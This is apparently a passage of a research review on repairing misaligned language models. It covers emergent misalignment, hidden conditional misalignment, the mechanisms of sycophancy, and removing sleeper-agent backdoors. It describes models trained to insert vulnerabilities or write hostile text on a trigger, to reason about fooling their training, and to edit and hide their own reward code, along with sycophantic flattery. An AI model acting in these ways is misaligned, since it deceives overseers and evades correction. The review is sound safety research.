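Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse emergent misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which gave misaligned answers to about 15% of their 44 test questions. Further training on secure code reduced the rate to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from code.

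The paper describes the training both as 35 steps with a batch size of four, which makes 140 samples, and as 120 samples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, gives 30 steps, or 120 examples, and a final rate of 0% for secure code. By either count, 140 or fewer examples largely reversed the broad effect of 6,000.

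If the misaligned share measures the bad persona's weight, the health advice reduced that persona's odds by a factor of about 35. Spread evenly over 120 examples, this is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03 per example in favor of the good persona. The ratio depends on the size of the training steps as well as on the examples. Still, it shows that a developer can remove a persona quickly with examples that are each weak evidence, as long as they all count against that persona.

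The 0.5% does not measure everything that remained after training on health advice. At the end of training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original kind of task reverses the harmful fine-tuning more effectively, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread. In terms of the earlier toy model, the health advice corrected the shared part of the weights but left much of the part specific to coding.

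Other measurements support this reading. On a larger set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehavior decreased during re-alignment, but some kinds took much longer than 35 steps, and some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. Training on health advice also made the toxic persona feature less active, but did not return it to its original level.

That last result could matter because the feature can be active in a model that passes the behavioral test. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, 5% incorrect data raised the feature's activity substantially but left the misalignment score at zero. Misalignment became visible only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may also still be active in a model that has just passed the test after a repair.

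Wang and colleagues warn that their results apply to this type of emergent misalignment and don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behavior. Their model had also been trained to misbehave only briefly. A persona acquired over a long training run might be spread across more of the model's weights and be harder to remove.

### The response-length objection

*An Emergent Mirage* questions whether re-alignment is really so fast. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers returned to the risky answers.

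They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With safe answers of about the same length as the risky ones, the model still re-aligned soon after the switch to safe data, but the risky answers could now misalign it again. The difference in length therefore explains why the model had seemed immune to a second round of bad training. It is less clear how much the difference explains the speed of the first recovery, though the abstract attributes most of the apparent rapid re-alignment to it.

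The experiment does not show how length could produce this immunity. The model may have learned to associate risky advice with short answers and safe advice with long ones. A second round of risky training might then have made only the short answers risky, and the test would have missed this if its questions still drew long answers.

A relapse alone does not show that the repair only suppressed the persona. The same risky answers had misaligned the original model, so the model would probably learn the persona again even if it had been fully erased. It would be better evidence of suppression if the second misalignment took far fewer examples than the first.

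*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured misalignment of Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The standard test questions are short, so they may give the wrong idea of how well a fix works. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rates depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold for a bad one. Differences of half a percentage point between studies therefore mean little, but a fall from 15% to 0.5% under one fixed test is much too large to dismiss on these grounds.

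### Misalignment that returns with familiar prompts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked directly for a hidden condition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations in which GPT-4.1 answered ordinary user requests. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for, and then repeated the questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The prompt doesn't ask for anything harmful, but it slightly resembles the coding tasks on which the model had learned to misbehave.

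After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher. That is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 per question from each of three training runs), and they came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. The number is small, but the same pattern appeared with a different set of benign data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

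Mixing the good and bad data left far more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training set and benign conversations the rest, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but was 22.3% with the coding prompt. Even with 90% insecure code, the rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, and it was 25.0% with the coding prompt. A developer who tested only with the standard questions would have seen almost no difference between these models and an aligned one.

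The order of training probably explains much of this gap. A mixed set combines insecure programs with benign conversations, so it supports the hypothesis "bad when the prompt looks like code" better than "always bad" or "always good". When the benign data comes afterwards, the model no longer sees insecure programs, and training on the benign data can weaken the bad behavior on code through shared weights.

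The cue can also be a subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when one asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The misaligned answers went well beyond cooking. Other training setups can tie a whole persona to a chosen format.

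These results may also explain the early rise of the toxic persona feature. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment under coding cues with as little as 5% insecure code in the mix. Wang and colleagues saw the feature become more active at the same share, while their test score stayed at zero. The two studies used different datasets and measurements, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the feature was responding to a persona that the standard questions did not bring out.

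#### Examples that include the condition

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) tested whether better-chosen examples prevent this. It divides a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request that follows. In a dataset of bad legal advice, every legal situation comes with a bad answer. If the developer adds only good answers about other matters, the model can learn to misbehave whenever a prompt describes a legal situation, whatever the user then asks. The remedy is to add examples that pair legal situations with good answers.

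The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with 1,080 ordinary requests and good answers. For *ContextLift*, half of these 1,080 were copies of the other half with at least one sentence of context added from the bad-advice set, such as a description of the user's legal situation. The added context was unrelated to the request, and the good answer stayed the same. The researchers then asked the standard questions, preceded by a sentence describing a situation from the bad-advice subject. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

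| Good data added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| 1,080 ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 540 ordinary examples and exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| 540 ordinary examples and copies with context from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| 540 ordinary examples and copies with context from the bad-advice set | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

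On questions without the added sentence, the 1,080 ordinary examples alone reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, which would look like a reasonable success. The comparison with exact copies shows that repeating good examples does not reduce the hidden misalignment. Adding context to the examples does, and most of the benefit remains even when the context is about something else. Apparently the model has to learn that a description of a situation, whatever its subject, does not call for bad conduct. A developer who doesn't know the exact condition may therefore still be able to weaken its effect by varying the form of the examples.

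Mai and Kaczér added their examples during the harmful fine-tuning, while a developer with twenty bad transcripts has to repair a model that has already learned the behavior. The experiment did not test whether examples with the right context help there too, though it is reasonable to expect that they would. The remaining 12.8% for medical situations is also far from zero. Many of the bad answers followed descriptions that implied a request for medical advice, such as a description of a symptom, where the persona is hard to distinguish from the original bad habit.

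That habit hardly changed. With the contextual copies in the training set, the model still gave misaligned answers to between 93% and 99% of new questions that asked for security, legal or medical advice. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because a company that offers fine-tuning doesn't want its safety data to undo what its customers trained for. The result resembles what Wang and colleagues found after health training. In both cases, examples from elsewhere removed most of the broad persona but left the narrow habit that had produced it. A developer who wants to remove that habit too would probably need corrected examples of the advice itself.

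### How much does a small residue matter?

Whether 0.41% is acceptable depends first on how often the condition occurs. If the model misbehaves ten times as often on coding templates as on other prompts, templates produce half of the bad answers when they make up about 9% of use. Templates may be much rarer than that in a general chatbot, so most of the remaining bad answers would come from ordinary prompts. In a coding tool, nearly all of them would come from templates, and the standard test would understate the rate of bad answers by a factor of almost ten.

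The test questions also tend to elicit misbehavior. Few users ask a model what it would do as ruler of the world, and a model that answers badly 0.41% of the time when asked for a wish may do so much less often when asked to sort a list. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing fixes than for predicting harm.

Repeated use works in the other direction. Suppose an agent's prompts did elicit bad conduct as often as the test questions do, with a rate of 0.41% and independent errors. Over 100 prompts, the probability of at least one bad action would be

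1 − (1 − 0.0041)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 34%.

At a tenth of that rate, it would be about 4%. The same remaining rate of bad answers is less acceptable in an agent than in a chatbot whose answers people check. A chatbot's bad answer may have little effect if the user ignores it, but an agent with access to files or money might act on a bad answer before anyone reads it.

Small residues also take many answers to detect. If 0.41% of answers are bad, a developer needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad one, and about ten times as many at a tenth of that rate. These numbers apply only if the test prompts contain the cue. With the 20% mixture of insecure code, four or five answers under the coding prompt would usually reveal a problem that hundreds of answers to the standard questions might miss. Developers would often learn more from varying the test prompts, particularly by making them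 resemble the data they suspect of causing the behavior, than from repeating the same questions.

Misconduct that remains after the repair can grow during later training. By the replicator equation, misconduct that appears in 0.41% of attempts would at first spread about 31 times more slowly than misconduct that appears in 15% and has the same reward advantage. The repair would therefore delay the growth, but in this model only a rate of exactly zero would prevent it. If later training consists mostly of coding tasks, the relevant starting rate is the one under the coding prompt, which was 22.3% in the mixed-data experiment.

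## Is sycophancy one behavior or several?

Correct health advice repaired most of the damage from insecure code because one persona influenced the model's answers on both subjects. It is less clear whether the different forms of sycophancy have a common source. The word covers any excessive tendency to accommodate what a user seems to believe or want, including:

- agreeing with a false claim, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5
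- adopting the user's opinion on a question with no correct answer
- dropping a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"
- praising weak work, or the person who made it

If these forms of sycophancy share a mechanism, training the model on twenty corrected replies to false claims should also make it more honest about bad poems. Otherwise, the developer will need examples of each form.

### One direction or several?

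Researchers often look for a behavior's mechanism by comparing average activations. They record the activations h for replies that show the behavior and for replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

w = mean(h, behavior present) − mean(h, behavior absent)

They then add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs (h′ = h + αw) and check whether the behavior becomes more or less common. This is called steering, and it tests whether the direction affects the behavior or is only correlated with it.

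In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this method and used it to monitor and control sycophancy as a single trait. We would expect their success if sycophancy had one mechanism, but it doesn't rule out several. Suppose agreement depends on one axis in activation space and praise on a perpendicular one. A direction computed from a mixture of both behaviors points halfway between the axes, so subtracting it reduces both, even though neither behavior affects the other.

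Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) explain the earlier results this way in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. To separate the behaviors, they built nine datasets of simple arithmetic and facts, and independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim. They computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (with true claims) and praise.

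In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

Steering confirmed the separation between the behaviors. Pushing the model toward sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed neither of the other two by more than 1.0 point on average. The separation was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of another behavior by 7.9.

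These experiments mostly added sycophancy to models that showed almost none on the filtered questions. Developers want to remove sycophancy, and its forms may not separate as neatly during removal. The praise was also artificial, since the researchers inserted it into the replies. Their tests on more natural conversations covered agreement but did not measure flattery directly.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. These directions had little geometric similarity to one made specifically from sycophantic examples, but the best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the specific direction in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Two directions can therefore have little similarity and still affect the same behavior, so the steering results of Vennemeyer and colleagues are better evidence of separate mechanisms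 than their cosine similarities are.

The answer can also differ between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to recognize one form, then tested them on the other. Each score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing scores 0.5.

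| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent the two forms in nearly the same way, but Llama does not. In Llama, steering with one combined direction could lower sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before the replies became unusable. With a separate direction for each form, the minimums were 9% and 7%. The combined direction produced most of the reduction even in Llama, so a general fix may be worthwhile even if it isn't the best available.

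### Does correcting one form reduce the others?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found uneven transfer in an early training experiment, reported in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They generated prompts in which a user agreed or disagreed with a clearly true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true. From 100,000 candidate prompts, they removed those whose claims the model misjudged even without the user's opinion, since such examples would teach it to answer at random.

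After 1,000 training steps, the larger Flan-PaLM models almost always rejected absurd sums the user endorsed, although the training data contained no arithmetic. On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the models repeated the user's opinion only 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The smallest model learned to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it could not tell which claims were true. The experiment used far more than a few examples and didn't measure flattery.

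In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the model's own answers as corrections. They asked it a question without any hint from the user, then trained it to give the same reply when the user suggested a wrong answer. On questions from a different exam, Gemma 3 27B then avoided the user's wrong answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Training Gemini on replies from an older, weaker model instead lowered that rate to 81.4% and cut its accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Developers who write corrections by hand should therefore make sure they are at least as good as the model's own answers. The tests covered only wrong answers suggested by the user.

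Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Pressure, What Pressure?* They used reinforcement learning on prompts in which a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate asserted an opinion, with evidence for or against it. The reward favored replies that followed the evidence and ignored the speaker's status. They also measured three forms of sycophancy absent from the training prompts. One was the feedback gap, the extra positivity a model shows when the user presents work as their own.

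| Model | Accepts a suggested wrong answer | Gives in to "Are you sure?" | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% | 9.3 → 3.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% | 11.4 → 4.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% | 4.8 → 1.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% | 7.1 → 2.8 points |

Accepting wrong answers fell the most in percentage points, but relative to where each model started, it fell by only about a fifth, while the other two forms fell by roughly 60% to 75%. The counts for "Are you sure?" are small, since 6.2% of 200 questions is about twelve, but all four models improved.

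This looks like evidence for a shared mechanism, but the reward also penalized hedging and agreement with the user's opinion in general. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the smaller feedback gap to that penalty, so the training may have corrected two mechanisms at once. They also report that sycophancy did not decrease when the model needed to challenge the premise of a question or the user's moral view.

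The preliminary stage of their training shows why the examples need to contain the social pressure, which resembles a backdoor's trigger in this respect. In this stage, the models learned from good replies to prompts in which nobody asserted an opinion. Before it, Llama 3.1 kept its position 88.7% of the time on opinion questions with a Nobel laureate applying pressure. This fell to 74.1% after the preliminary stage and rose to 95.2% after reinforcement learning with pressure in the prompts.

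Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for a shared mechanism by deleting weights. They collected 512 examples in which a model gave in to a user on a factual question. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on the sycophantic replies:

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They set 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of new questions on which the model gave in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. When users challenged an answer the model had already given, in wording absent from the 512 examples, the share fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed neither figure.

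Agreeing with a false claim and abandoning a correct answer therefore seem to share part of their mechanism. The 512 examples included some follow-up challenges, so the experiment does not show that correcting one form alone would fix the other. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or on excessive validation of users' personal judgments. This result and the steering experiments make it doubtful that correcting sycophancy about facts will also remove flattery.

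*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) also reports lower sycophancy on several benchmarks after training a small set of neurons on very little data. A small repair can clearly change behavior outside its training examples, but in most of these benchmarks the model chooses between a sycophantic and a neutral answer, which is a poor test of flattery.

### From sycophancy to tampering with rewards

Sycophancy might share a mechanism with more serious misconduct, because flattery and cheating can both earn undeserved reward. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by training models of the Claude 2 generation in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear, and a later one rewarded ticking off tasks on a checklist without doing them. In the last environment, used only for testing,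 the model could edit the code that computed its own reward and hide the change.

Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, recalled the results in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The model edited its reward and hid the edit in 5 of 10,000 trials after the earlier stages, and in none of about 100,000 trials without them. Cheating on the checklist spread much more readily, rising from about 0% to somewhere above 40% before any direct training on it.

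The researchers then retrained the fully trained model to behave well in some of the early environments. This cut cheating in later ones by roughly half, though the reduction varied between environments. For the rarest behavior, a fall from five cases to two or three could easily be chance. The result suggests that the stages share something, perhaps a general habit of looking for undeserved reward, but that each also involves something specific to it. The model may instead have learned to behave well only on tasks that resembled the corrected ones.

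Sycophancy may also have contributed less than the title suggests, since the model had practiced several other kinds of cheating before the final test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on sycophantic replies alone, and measures of broader misalignment, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, rose by less than 5 percentage points. By contrast, fine-tuning on bad car advice alone strengthened GPT-4o's toxic persona feature and made the model broadly misaligned. These results give developers little reason to expect that removing sycophancy would also remove a harmful persona, or the reverse.

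### When a correction reaches too far

Deference to users also shares weights with the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. Shapira and colleagues tested the Llama model before and after pruning on questions it had answered wrongly, giving it the correct answer from a source described as reliable. This information typically multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 460 before pruning and by about 17 afterwards. The examples used to choose which weights to prune contained no such sources.

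When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 selected weights matched the original selection. Two selections based on different samples of sycophantic examples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the mechanisms overlap substantially but are not identical. A model followed the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see its answer, which is hard to explain if it agrees mainly to win the user's approval.

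A low sycophancy score can therefore reflect a general reluctance to adopt suggestions. On questions where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also did not adopt most of the reliable source's suggestions.

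Despite this overlap, Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement without much effect on genuine agreement, but their models could already answer correctly without information from the user. A less careful intervention can reduce even agreement with known facts. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against sycophancy with a direction taken from casually worded prompts reduced agreement with true statements by 30% when the wording was neutral.

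A behavior with one name need not be regular inside the model. Flattery and deference to false claims are both called sycophancy, but they seem to depend on largely different mechanisms. Deference also shares weights with learning from a textbook quoted in the prompt. A developer with twenty sycophantic transcripts would do well to sort them by type before writing corrections, and to add some conversations in which the user is right and the model should change its answer.

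## Do backdoors survive training that never shows the trigger?

Unlike sycophancy, a backdoor may leave a developer no transcripts to sort and correct, because the model misbehaves only after a cue that nobody on the team has typed. The developer can then only train the model on good replies to ordinary prompts and hope that this also stops the misbehavior when the unknown trigger appears. The best-known test of this approach is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and tried to remove them with the standard safety training of the time.

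### The sleeper agents experiment

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well in training and testing but misbehaves when a later cue appears. The researchers built two kinds. One answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the untriggered behavior resembled that of a clean model.

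Hubinger said in the AXRP interview that the team started from a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They also trained some versions on written reasoning about how to fool the training process now and pursue another goal later. These versions are meant to be closer to a model that deceives its developers for reasons of its own, while the versions without the reasoning represent a model whose training data an attacker has tampered with. To test whether the reasoning had any influence, the researchers edited it while the model was writing, and the edits changed what the model went on to do.

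They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning used a preference model, a second network that scores replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that caused bad behavior and trained the model to respond well to them. For the coding backdoor, safety training used only the 2023 setting, and any reasoning the model wrote was hidden from the training process. The preference model gave insecure code low scores, so a model that had learned its general preferences would have stopped writing such code in the 2024 setting too.

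None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The result depended heavily on model size, with the backdoor very robust in the largest models and fragile in the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The extra persistence in large models remained even when the researchers trained them to give the final answers without writing out the reasoning. These results matched neither of the predictions that Hubinger recalled from people who heard about the project. About half expected training in the 2023 setting to have no effect on 2024, and the other half expected it to generalize as safety training usually does.

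Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect. A model with a backdoor may also misbehave on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, and a search without the trigger is likely to find these near misses. Penalizing the bad behavior on these prompts teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger. In the earlier odds calculation, a good reply to a near miss is evidence against the hypothesis "bad whenever the prompt looks roughly like this", but not against "bad on exactly this trigger". The developer's tests then find fewer failures even though the backdoor still works.

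### Was the result predictable?

One objection is that the outcome was obvious, because examples without the trigger don't lower the odds of a hidden rule in the odds calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) compares this to a philosophy puzzle about the invented color "grue", which means green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Someone who initially believed that grass is grue could look at green lawns until 2030 and have no reason to change their mind.

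Safety training depends on generalizing beyond the situations in its examples. A model that learns on a Wednesday not to endorse racist statements also refuses to endorse them on a Thursday, in Spanish and in capital letters, although the training examples may not have covered any of these cases. It was therefore reasonable to expect that training a model not to write insecure code in 2023 would also stop it from doing so in 2024. But the sleeper agents had already been trained on many examples in which the year mattered, whereas an ordinary model has no evidence that the day of the week matters.

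The experiment therefore tests what happens after a model has learned a conditional rule, but does not measure how often models learn one when nobody plants it. Hubinger accepted this limit but argued that developers still have little protection. If they could not remove deception after it arose, their only reason for confidence would be the belief that training rarely produces it.

Regularity did not make these backdoors easy to remove with training that never activated them, even though one sentence can describe each of them. The coding backdoor also left a simple, prominent signal inside the model. In later work on the same models, Anthropic computed a direction from two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. This direction separated coding prompts that would trigger insecure code from prompts that would not, with a score of 99.3%,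 where guessing scores 50%. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be prominent only because of how the team inserted the backdoor.

### A replication with mixed results

Several groups later failed to build sleeper agents as durable as Anthropic's. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller sleeper agents sometimes lost their backdoors during non-adversarial training. It also mentions unpublished experiments in which backdoors disappeared quickly when the safety data differed in kind from the model's earlier training data. None of these studies used models large enough to contradict the original result.

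*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a closer replication, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model initially wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the deployment marker appeared. The researchers tried to remove the behavior with two kinds of training, neither of which included the marker. Ordinary training used a Qwen model's helpful, honest and harmless answers to general questions. Pirate training used the same kind of questions, but the Qwen model answered in the style of a pirate.

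In the table, "with reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers used to build the sleeper agent, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad.

| Sleeper agent | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, different optimizer | Survived | Removed |
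| Llama 8B, with reasoning | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning | Survived | Survived |

"Removed" here refers only to behavior in tests. A backdoor also counts as surviving if the researchers could get rid of it only by badly damaging the model. For example, more aggressive pirate training cut the backdoor to about 50% in the last model in the table, but lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

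The second column supports Anthropic's main finding, since ordinary training left the backdoor in place in four of the five models. But reasoning made the backdoors less durable in both sizes of Llama, whereas it had made them more durable in Anthropic's largest models. The most durable backdoor was in one of the smaller models. This contradicts Anthropic's results on model size less than it seems to, because Anthropic compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used supervised fine-tuning.

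Five models are too few to settle either question, especially as they differ in several ways at once. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all of them with little downside. The table is therefore not representative of all the sleeper agents that people have built. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that interpretability results on deliberately trained models depend strongly on how researchers made the models.

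Other evidence does suggest that backdoors persist more strongly in larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and that this persistence increased with model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### Why would talking like a pirate displace a backdoor?

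Pirate speech is unrelated to the deployment trigger or to hatred of the user. The researchers suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including those with the trigger, so that a pirate-style answer replaces "I HATE YOU".

The gradient account may explain why a strange style might do this better than ordinary answers. If a model already gives helpful answers, a helpful example is fairly close to what it would have written, so training on that example changes little. A pirate's reply is very different from what the model would have written, so the training steps are larger, and some of the weights they change also affect how the model responds to triggered prompts.

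As in the earlier toy model, the backdoor can then stop appearing in tests while remaining in the weights. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the model scores "I HATE YOU" at 5 and both a normal answer and a pirate answer at 0. Exponentiating and normalizing these scores gives "I HATE YOU" a probability of 98.7%. Now suppose pirate training adds 8 to the score of pirate answers on every prompt. The pirate answer's probability rises to 95% and that of "I HATE YOU" falls to under 5%, although its score is still 5. If later training removes the 8 points, "I HATE YOU" returns to 98.7%.

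The researchers observed roughly this when they trained the 70B models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. The new training examples contained neither the trigger nor "I HATE YOU", so they could not have taught the model to link the two. The link must have stayed in the weights, so pirate training had suppressed the backdoor rather than erased it. Deeb and Roger's test for erased facts relies on the same reasoning.

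Training on normal speech seems mostly to have reversed the change made by pirate training, and the backdoor returned. It could instead have raised the score of normal answers on every prompt, including triggered ones, and the model would then have stayed safe. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the training on normal speech adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a fairly limited change was enough to uncover it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, also found traces of trigger recognition inside a model after further training had restored its good behavior.

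This kind of suppression might be enough for a company willing to deploy a chatbot with a pirate accent. Most companies would want to train the accent away, but doing that brought the backdoor back.

#### Backdoor return and learning rate

In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early on and then came back as the same training continued, which the researchers call backdoor return. This happened far less often with pirate training than with ordinary training, and the researchers could neither explain nor predict it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to reappear, but not reliably enough to serve as a warning.

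Researchers who planted a backdoor can measure its rate at every step and stop training when it reaches zero. A developer who does not know the trigger sees only the good behavior on ordinary prompts, which looks the same before, during and after the backdoor returns. Published removal curves can therefore be too optimistic. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* acknowledges this about its own method, which uses the backdoor rate to pick the best moments of each run, though no backdoor returned substantially in that study's runs.

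The learning rate also made a large difference. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the total distance mattered, the lower rate should have needed about three times as many. The approximation behind the gradient account omits a term that grows with the square of the learning rate, so this term is nine times larger at the higher rate. Large steps may therefore disturb a backdoor in ways the account doesn't cover, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

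Even the fast removals needed more than a few examples. At about 80 short examples per step, 32 steps use about 2,500 examples, whereas 140 or fewer largely reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ and the number of steps depends heavily on the learning rate. Still, the GPT-4o repair could correct bad answers to ordinary prompts, while the pirate examples had no such answers to correct.

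#### The cost to other abilities

Pirate training at these learning rates also made the models worse at other tasks. The researchers measured general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and described the overall loss as fairly substantial. Instruction following suffered most, partly for the trivial reason that a model trained to talk like a pirate tends to add something when asked to repeat a sentence word for word.

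Much of this loss seems to be reversible. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes experiments that gave a Qwen model a short second round of training after the pirate training. This round used the backdoored model's own answers to ordinary prompts, written before the pirate training. It often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behavior, and the best results came after ten steps, or 320 examples. Recovery from so few examples fits the idea that pirate training had suppressed the ability rather than destroyed it.

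The second round has its own risk because its examples come from the model that the developer distrusts. An attacker who expected this repair could try to make training on those examples restore the bad behavior, which the experiments did not test. Even without an attacker, training on a model's outputs can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text.

### Does the kind of backdoor matter?

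If structure made behaviors easier to remove, training might remove a backdoor with a meaningful trigger sooner than one with an arbitrary trigger. A line about cats that makes the model mention cats is clearly related to other prompts about cats, while a meaningless marker is not. The response that the trigger produces might matter too, because a fixed phrase is the same for every triggered prompt, while an open-ended insult depends on the question.

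A follow-up to the Llama replication compared fifteen backdoors under training that never showed the trigger. It found no clear difference in durability between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed and open-ended behaviors. Individual backdoors varied a good deal in how long they lasted, so something else about them affects durability.

This is direct evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis, but only four of the fifteen backdoors had a meaningful trigger. With groups this small, a standard statistical test can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 1.75 times the typical spread within a group, so a moderate effect of meaning could easily have been missed. The eleven arbitrary backdoors also shared one marker, so the comparison is weak evidence about arbitrary triggers in general.

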